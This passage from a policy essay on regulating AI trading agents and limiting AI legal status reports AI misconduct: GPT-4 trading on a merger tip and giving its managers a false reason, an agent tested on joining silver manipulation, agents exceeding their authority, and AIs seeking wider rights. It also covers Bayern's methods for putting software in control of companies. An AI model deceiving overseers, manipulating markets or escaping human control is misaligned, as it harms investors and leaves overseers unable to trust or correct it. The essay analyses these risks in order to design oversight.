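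A newer experiment, *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), tests whether an agent will join in manipulation when another trader asks. A small Google model, Gemma 3 12B, plays Deutsche Bank's trader. It receives 46 real chats, dated 2007 to 2013, in which traders at Deutsche Bank and UBS discussed the silver market. It then trades on five simulated days with real silver prices from 2011. Every 15 minutes it gets a market update and chooses an action, and its trades move the price. At one point, UBS asks it to help "push silver down". The experiment varies how UBS frames the request and measures how much investors lose when the falling price triggers their automatic sell orders. Regulators could use the same method to test an agent before a firm gives it real money.

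In the best-known experiment on insider dealing by AI, from 2023, researchers at Apollo Research had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio and gave it a tip about a secret merger. It had been told that its managers disapproved of insider trading, but it usually bought the shares and then gave them a false reason. The result doesn't show how newer models act, since they may behave better or be better at hiding misconduct, but it is a reason to test them.

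In Alpha Arena, a contest that the company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six language models each traded crypto derivatives with $10,000 of real money. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 per cent and DeepSeek's model about 5 per cent. The other four, from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, lost between 31 and 63 per cent. Together, the six lost about 28 per cent of the starting money in just over two weeks. Each model had only one account and traded with a lot of borrowed money, so luck could explain much of the ranking. Stronger models have since replaced all six. Nof1 owned the money throughout, so the models needed no legal rights to trade it.

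### What regulators have found

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models could all trade the same way and make a shock worse. It also said that an autonomous model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, also treats flash crashes and silent collusion as plausible risks, and both warnings apply regardless of who owns the trading account.

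American regulators are still deciding how their rules apply to AI trading agents. The agenda for the CFTC's forum on 28 October 2026 included a session on the question, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, has warned that trading agents can act beyond their authority, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that lawmakers have questioned the SEC about investor protection since the broker Robinhood launched AI trading tools.

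### A rule for each harm

| Harm | Trading that can cause it | Main existing rule | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Any | Limits and kill switches at each firm | Stress tests that assume all users of one model sell at once |
| Manipulation | Any | Bans on manipulation, though many American ones require proof of intent | A test based on the effect of the orders |
| Collusion | Discretionary or ownerless | A ban on agreements between competitors | Retaliation tests for learning algorithms |
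| Insider dealing | Discretionary or ownerless | A ban on trading on inside information | Records of what an agent has read |
| Build-up of wealth by AI | Ownerless | Customer identification | A ban on ownership |

Manipulation is the clearest case for changing American law. Suppose an agent learns that placing and cancelling large buy orders raises the price of shares it wants to sell. The American ban on spoofing in futures markets applies only if the trader intended to cancel the orders, and the owner may not have known what the agent was doing. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that are likely to give misleading signals, even if nobody can prove an intent to mislead. A similar American rule would avoid the argument over whether software can intend anything.

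Preventing insider dealing requires controlling what information an AI agent can access. Banks keep staff who work on mergers apart from traders, but two agents that share a memory could defeat that separation without anyone sending a message. The bank should give the agents separate memories and record which documents each one reads. Investigators could then check whether the trading agent had read the merger documents before it bought the shares.

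An ownership ban directly addresses only one harm on the list, the build-up of wealth. If nobody spent any of it, $10 million earning 7 per cent a year would grow to about $8.7 billion in a century. A human owner would spend some of the money and leave the rest to heirs, while an AI might do neither and could use the fortune to buy political influence. This danger is still distant. Realtid cites research in which AI-built portfolios failed to beat ordinary index funds. AI Frontiers also concedes that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate wealth without any legal status.

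### Wording for three rules

An ownership ban covers only ownerless trading:

> No AI system may own a security or derivative, or be the customer on a brokerage account. Any security or derivative that an AI system acquires belongs to the person who deployed the system. This section does not stop an AI system from trading for an account that a human being or an organisation owns. It does not affect a fund that the law reserves for paying victims.

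The last sentence lets a human trustee invest the fund that backs a liability-only status. A drafter may also want to cover companies that no longer have a human owner or controller. Requiring every company that holds shares to have a human controller would work better than requiring a human owner, because many charities and foundations have no owners.

A discretion ban also covers AI that chooses trades for human owners:

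> No one may let an AI system decide whether to trade a security, or which security to trade, unless a named human has approved that trade. This section does not apply to software that only carries out a human's order, or that follows written rules which a human could apply without it.

The final words matter because without them a firm could describe a trained model as a set of fixed rules. The exemption lets an index fund track its index automatically, but many hedge funds would have to change how they work. If a fund's software proposed 2,000 trades a day and an employee spent ten seconds on each, she would need more than five and a half hours to approve them and would not have time to understand any of them.

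A conduct rule applies whoever trades:

> The owner of an account is responsible for every order from it, whether a human or software chose it, unless an intruder took over the account. A broker must check each order against limits on price, size and total exposure that neither the customer nor the customer's software can change. A named human must be able to cancel all of an account's open orders at once. No one may place orders that are likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, unless the orders have a legitimate reason and follow accepted market practice. The order record must identify any AI model that chose the trade.

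The rule leaves the owner responsible if somebody tricks her agent with a hidden instruction, because she chose to give it control of her account. The rule's last sentence builds on British order records, which already include a code for the person or algorithm responsible for an investment decision, according to the FCA's *Content and format of order records as referred to in Article 28*. Naming the underlying model as well would show regulators how much of a market depends on it. If half the sell orders in a crash came from agents running on one model, regulators could ask its developer what had gone wrong.

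| | Ownership ban | Discretion ban | Conduct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading covered | Ownerless | Ownerless and discretionary | All, including trading by humans |
| Harms it reduces | Build-up of wealth by AI | Possibly all five, if humans examine each trade | Crashes and manipulation; it also helps to trace insider dealing |
| Cost to ordinary automated trading | Almost none | Very high | Low for firms that already have these controls; higher for brokers that serve private investors' agents |
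| Enforceability | Good at brokers, poor for crypto wallets | Poor, because an order does not show who chose it | Good, because brokers can check orders automatically |
| Flight to other markets | Small | Large | Small for traders that still need the same exchange |

The discretion ban is the worst of the three. It would cost the most, and an investor could evade it by approving whatever her agent suggested, since a regulator looking at the order would see only her approval. The conduct rule also relies somewhat on customers being honest about which model chose a trade, but its limits would work even if they lied.

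Brokers can identify agents more reliably by giving them their own channel. Charles Schwab is one of the firms that stop outside agents from moving customers' money, but it plans a separate connection that would let them read balances and research (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*). A broker could use a similar channel to accept an agent's trades under lower limits.

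An American state could pass the ownership ban, but should leave the conduct rule to Congress and the federal regulators. Federal law limits the extra requirements that states may place on brokers, including those on capital and records. A fund could also avoid a state discretion ban by moving its trading desk to another state and buying the same shares on the same exchange.

The conduct rule is harder to escape because it applies where the order enters the market. A fund that moved its servers abroad would still need a broker with access to the New York Stock Exchange, and that broker would have to check its orders. The EU already takes this approach. ESMA holds an EU investment firm responsible even if its algorithm comes from a company outside the EU that has no authorisation there.

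Crypto markets are the most likely way for AI agents to get around all three rules. The Alpha Arena models traded on Hyperliquid, an exchange where traders can connect a wallet without going through a broker. Some exchanges of this kind offer contracts that follow the price of ordinary shares, so an agent can profit from a rise in a company's share price without owning any shares. The wording above therefore covers derivatives, but it will have little effect on these exchanges unless regulators can also enforce it against the people who run them.

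## Stopping a narrow status from widening

Bans on voting, banking and trading each block a particular use of a right. A state that also creates a liability-only status has to keep it from growing into something larger. Suppose a state gives the copper importer's purchasing agent such a status, backed by a $1 million fund, and wants it to do nothing except make money available to victims. The status could widen in four ways:

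- A general statute gives a right to "any person", and the agent now counts as one.
- A court extends constitutional rights to the agent, as courts have done for companies.
- Another state or country gives a similar agent more rights, and this state has to recognise them.
- The agent runs a company and uses the company's rights.

A blanket ban would remove the status altogether, but it would not stop an agent from running a company, because the company would be the legal person.

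### Laws that apply to every "person"

Many state public records laws let "any person" request documents. If the purchasing agent were legally a person, it could file thousands of requests in its own name, even though no legislator had voted to let it.

Companies have gained rights in this way. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court allowed a family-owned chain of craft shops to claim a religious exemption from a rule on health insurance. The Court applied a federal law that protects "a person's" exercise of religion, and a general definition in federal law says that "person" includes companies unless the context indicates otherwise. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) mentions this ruling alongside *Citizens United* as an expansion of company rights. The two rulings differ in a way that matters to a drafter, because Congress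 could reverse *Hobby Lobby* by rewriting a statute, while *Citizens United* rests on the Constitution.

Courts sometimes read the word "person" narrowly. In 1993 the US Supreme Court decided that only human beings can use a law that lets a "person" too poor to pay court fees sue without paying them. A legislature that leaves "person" undefined is relying on judges to read it narrowly in cases about AI too.

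### How companies gained constitutional rights

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026), when the United States was founded, a business corporation had only the powers listed in its charter. Courts then added rights that no charter mentioned. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), a tax dispute, the Chief Justice announced before the argument that the Court thought equal protection applied to corporations. The opinion gave no reasons for this. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Court protected companies from unreasonable searches but refused them the privilege against self-incrimination. *Citizens United* followed in 2010.

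Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, considers company rights the best legal analogy for robot rights, but a bad precedent. He thinks these rights have mainly weakened workers, consumers and voters by giving capital more influence over politics and law.

Ehrett describes two ways in which existing case law could move AI towards personhood. One is through the rights of the company that owns the AI. After a teenager who had used the chatbot service Character.AI killed himself, his family sued the company. It replied that the First Amendment protects speech whatever its source, including speech by non-human corporations. Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the question open. A narrow status would neither cause nor prevent this kind of claim, because the right belongs to the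 company.

The other way involves court cases about animals. In the 2010s the Nonhuman Rights Project asked New York courts to free two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, on the ground that they were legal persons. It cited their self-awareness, planning and social rules. An appeal court refused because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or be held accountable for their actions. Ehrett thinks courts should reject AI personhood for the same reason.

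That reason would be weaker against an AI that already had duties under a statute. A badly drafted liability-only status could give an AI the duties that the chimpanzees lacked. To avoid this, a legislature can place the duties on whoever deploys the AI and let a human trustee run the fund, so that the AI has no duties to cite.

Ehrett also expects developers to speak for any AI persons, since an AI cannot exist without hardware that somebody else controls. An AI might then have the backing of one of the richest companies in the world, rather than a campaign group like the one that supported the chimpanzees.

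### Bayern's company without members

An AI may not need any new status to get a company's powers. In Bayern (2014), *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed an LLC with no members, meaning no owners. He set out the method and answered his critics in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). It has four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
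2. She has it adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever the software decides.
3. She transfers the software, and any machines it runs on, to the company.
4. She leaves the company, which now has no members.

The software could then buy a building or sign a contract through the company, and no human inside the company could object. The software would not have to be intelligent. A simple program that sells data storage would be enough, with a lawyer on retainer to answer lawsuits. The company would still have to obey outside regulation, and the state could still seek to dissolve it.

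Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, objects to the last step. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so he argues that a company without members is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the statute sometimes lets a company survive without members. He adds that drafters of uniform state laws have had a rule since 1953 against putting substantive requirements into definitions.

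Bayern's argument about definitions is the stronger one, but the New York section shows only that a company can survive a gap between members, not that the gap can last forever. As he acknowledges, New York's law and the uniform act that many states follow both set a default time limit for finding a new member. Virginia's law has no such limit, so it is a better place to try the method.

The founder could also avoid the dispute by forming two LLCs, making each the only member of the other, and then leaving both. Each company would then have a member, but no human would be in charge. Another of Bayern's methods keeps human members but makes them powerless. The founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to join, requires 990 of them to agree to any change, and pays 20 of them to promise to vote no. At most 980 can then vote yes, so the software stays in control. A law that only requires an LLC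 to have a human member would not stop this.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that Bayern's method works and considers it a threat to humanity. Through a company, he writes, an algorithm could own property, make contracts, hire lawyers, spend money on campaigns, and claim privacy, protection from searches, equal protection and free speech. It could also form more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them. LoPucki quotes Bayern, who compares personhood to fire because "it can be granted by anyone who already has it". He expects companies run by algorithms to do best in crime, because an algorithm has no body to arrest and no fear of death.

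His worry about detection remains justified. He says most American states register companies without finding out who controls them. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Banks are a better barrier because they ask for a human controller, and a memberless LLC would have to lie to name one.

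In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel writes that an AI running a company "inherits all those rights too", meaning the company's rights. Alexander and colleagues would say this confuses the AI with the company. In their example, a court can dissolve a grandfather's art supply business but not the grandfather. If the state dissolves an AI's company, the AI has no rights of its own to claim. But until then it can use the company's money and speech, so Hoel is right in practice about any company in which nobody can overrule the AI. He also applies the point to Delaware's proposal, but it is weaker there because the owner of a Delaware AI company could retrain the AI or dissolve the company at any time.

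### Why one permissive state may be enough

American states generally apply the law of the place where a company was formed to its internal affairs, meaning the relations among the company, its owners and its managers. So even if only Virginia agreed with Bayern and allowed an LLC without members, courts in other states, such as Ohio, would probably accept that the LLC existed and that its software could act for it.

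LoPucki adds that a company can move to another state quickly and cheaply, and that states compete for the fees. He expects this competition to end in "no meaningful regulation at all", and thinks it makes it virtually impossible for any one government to control algorithmic companies. He is too pessimistic about governments' power to regulate how such companies treat outsiders. When a Virginia company does business in Ohio, Ohio can still apply its own law on fraud, tax and accidents, though it can't easily change the rules on who runs that company.

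Foreign companies raise the same problem. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that the "non-human corporation" President Milei described would not have needed human shareholders. Argentina's bill is narrower, but a later one might not be. An American state could fine such a company or seize its assets if it had money within the state's reach, but only Argentina could dissolve it.

A state has more freedom to ignore a new status that another state gives directly to an AI, because there is no settled practice of recognising AI persons. However, the US Constitution requires states to honour one another's court judgments much more strictly than one another's statutes. Ohio could probably refuse to treat another state's AI person as a person under Ohio law, but if that AI won a $2 million judgment in its home state, an Ohio court would usually have to enforce it.

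### Two arguments that a halfway status cannot last

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) concludes that "almost any rights" granted to AI lead down a slippery slope to human disempowerment. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI personhood. Hoel says this would happen because people see AIs as human far more readily than they see companies that way, and because AIs can argue for their own rights. He says some AIs would use whatever rights they had to press for the status of a natural person, even if they were not conscious. He also thinks that rights inherently mean a loss of control, since their purpose is freedom from control.

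The argument is convincing for company-type status, because an AI with its own money could hire lobbyists and lawyers, and each victory would give it more means to seek the next. The argument is much less convincing for a fund run by a human trustee, which gives the AI neither money nor access to the courts. The AI could still ask for more rights, and humans might campaign for it, but they can do that today. Alexander and Simon reply that the law could let a government suspend even an AI with fundamental rights. This meets only part of the objection, because a power to suspend AIs does not address one that spends its money lawfully on elections.

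Alexander, Simon and Pinard have the opposite worry, that a halfway status might give some future AIs too little. They want the law to be coherent. In their account everything is an object, a natural person or a fictional person (their term for a juristic person), and these statuses do not mix. They agree that today's AI systems should remain objects. But they imagine people who want to marry a humanoid robot, leave it money or free it from its owner. Making the robot a kind of company would not help, since a company can't marry and can itself be owned.

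Alexander and colleagues conclude that the law should eventually recognise a small class of very human-like systems as natural persons. They argue that mixed statuses fail, and their main example is slavery, in which the law treated people as persons for some purposes and as property for others until the contradictions ended in war. But slavery was intolerable because enslaved people were human beings with lives of their own, so the example applies to AIs that have interests, not to a fund for copper suppliers. Alexander and colleagues nearly concede this when they say that fictional personhood might be adequate if the aim were only to provide a defendant in accident cases.

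The two papers disagree about whether a company-type status could turn into a human one. Alexander and colleagues say it makes no sense to "upgrade" a fictional person, because natural personhood depends on what a being is, not on the rights it has. They are right about legal doctrine, but Hoel's ratchet is political, since legislators used to AIs owning property might find it easier to pass a separate law recognising them as natural persons.

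People with good motives can also push to widen a status. Alexander and colleagues describe a 2025 project in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered Anthropic's model Claude incentives for safety reasons, and donated to a charity of its "choosing". Alexander and colleagues suggest that such offers would be more dependable if Claude could own assets. A legislature could get much of the benefit without creating a property right by letting a human trustee hold the money and carry out the promise.

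### Statuses that stayed limited

Neither argument explains why some partial statuses have hardly changed.

| Status | Example | Has it widened? | Who could press for more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property that a court can proceed against | *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) | No | Nobody; the owner already has rights |
| Religious idol | A 1925 case from British India | Little; human caretakers still sue for it | Its caretakers |
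| River | The Whanganui in New Zealand, since 2017 | No, though it is recent | The human bodies that act for it |
| Animal under welfare laws | Kiko and Tommy | Not to personhood; the courts refused | A campaign group |
| Company | *Santa Clara* to *Citizens United* | Greatly, but courts have not given it a constitutional right to vote | Owners with money to spend on lawsuits |

Alexander and colleagues point out that nobody wants to marry a river, and that a river does not ask for anything. The same is true of casks of wine. Company owners, however, could profit from each new right and could pay to argue for it. Companies have been litigating for more than a century, but they still don't have every human right. In places where companies can vote, such as Fenwick Island, a legislature gave them that right.

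An AI agent resembles a company more than a river, because its owner may profit from its rights and the agent can ask for them itself. Drafters should therefore keep the list of rights short and also prevent the AI from holding money that could pay for a campaign to lengthen it.

### Clauses that keep a status narrow

The first clause sets out everything that the status includes:

> An AI claims fund may hold money for victims, insure that money and pay claims. A human trustee acts for the fund in court. Neither the fund nor the AI system has any other right, power or legal capacity under this Act.

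Early company charters also had closed lists of permitted activities, but legislatures later let companies carry on any lawful business. A closed list prevents a status from widening by accident, but later legislators can still choose to widen it.

A second clause deals with other statutes:

> In the laws of this state, "person" does not include an AI system or an AI claims fund unless a law names it expressly. Where a civil law requires or forbids a person to do something, whoever deployed an AI system is responsible for its conduct.

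The last sentence avoids a weakness of Tennessee's definition, which removes an AI's duties without assigning them to anyone else. Ohio's bill, which excludes AI systems from its definition of "person", is another possible model. Ehrett warns, however, that the bill's definition of AI could cover almost any computing device, including a calculator. He also objects to its statement that AI is not conscious. Legislatures don't pass laws to clarify that hammers are not persons, so the denial suggests that AI might be conscious. The clause above therefore doesn't mention minds.

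A state's definition of "person" does not control how federal law uses the word. Federal bank rules, for instance, might still count the fund as a person, so the Act should also state that the fund is not a separate legal person and that the trustee holds the money.

Hoel and Aguirre ask for control by natural persons, registration, and decisions that humans can read in court, so that an AI cannot serve as a shield against liability. All three are compatible with a liability-only status:

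> No one may deploy an AI system under this Act until the registrar has recorded its deployer, its claims fund and a responsible human being who has accepted the role and can suspend the system at once. The deployer must keep the system's instructions, the information it received and a log of its actions for six years, in a form that a court can read without the system's help. If the role is vacant for 30 days, the deployer and any company hosting the system must suspend it.

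The clause calls for records instead of the AI's explanation because the reasoning a model reports may not be what produced its decision. In the copper case, the forged guarantee and the messages around it would be better evidence than anything the agent wrote afterwards about its motives.

The legislature also needs a way out. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not rewrite a college's charter, because the charter was a contract. States responded by reserving a power to change the charters they granted. An AI statute should do the same:

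> The legislature may change or end this status at any time, and no one acquires a lasting right to it. The registrar may cancel a registration on safety grounds before a hearing. This Act and every registration under it expire on 31 December 2031. The trustee must keep each fund open for three years after that date to pay claims for harm that occurred before it.

The last two sentences settle what Delaware's draft leaves open when it expires.

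The next clause is aimed at Bayern's methods:

> No AI system may be an owner, director or manager of a company. A company that lets an AI system make decisions for it must name a human who can, acting alone, immediately overrule or suspend the system. Any agreement that prevents, delays or penalises the use of this power is void. A company that goes 90 days without a named human must close.

A memberless LLC would have to close under this clause, and so would two LLCs that owned each other. The company with 1,000 members could continue only if one named human could overrule the software without asking the other members. Arbel and colleagues' proposed algorithmic corporation, which humans own and AIs run, would also need such a person. The clause can't stop a human from accepting the role and never using the power. Bayern also notes that operating agreements are private and that a founder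 could give a false name. The registrar could reduce that risk by checking the person's identity and requiring her to confirm each year that she still has the power. A state that wanted companies like Delaware's would have to drop the clause's ban on AI managers, but it could keep the rest.

A final clause covers entities from elsewhere:

> A legal status that another state or country gives an AI system creates no rights under the laws of this state. Before doing business in this state, a company formed elsewhere that lets an AI system make decisions for it must name a human being with the power to overrule or suspend the system.

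| Clause | Route it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of rights | Growth by interpretation of the Act | New rights from later legislatures and constitutional rights |
| Exclusion from "person" | General state statutes | Federal statutes |
| Responsible human | Part of the company route | A human who never intervenes |
| Registration and records | None alone; they make hidden control easier to find | Companies that do not register |
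| Revocation | None in advance; it lets the state reverse growth | Rights that a court bases on the Constitution |
| Expiry date | Growth that continues because nobody reviews the law | Renewal without a real review |
| Bar on AI control of companies | Memberless, cross-owned and deadlocked companies formed in the state | False names and companies formed elsewhere |
| Rule for outside entities | Part of the recognition route | Court judgments from other states, and sellers with no presence in the state |

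A state legislature cannot close the recognition route alone. A company formed elsewhere could argue that requiring a human with a veto interferes with its internal affairs or with trade between states. The state would have a stronger case if it required the same of its own companies. Congress could settle the matter by requiring every company in the country to have a human controller, which would also end the competition that LoPucki describes.

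A state has even less control over whether a status widens through constitutional law. A statute can say that an AI has no right to free speech, but federal courts decide what the US Constitution protects. A drafter could add that an AI's registration ends if a court finds that registration carries a constitutional right, but a judge might strike that down as a penalty for claiming the right. Giving the money to the trustee and the duties to the deployer is safer, because it leaves the AI with nothing on which to base a claim. A developer could still claim its chatbot's output as the developer's own speech. Ehrett would like courts to tie free speech more closely to human beings, but he expects that to take a long time.
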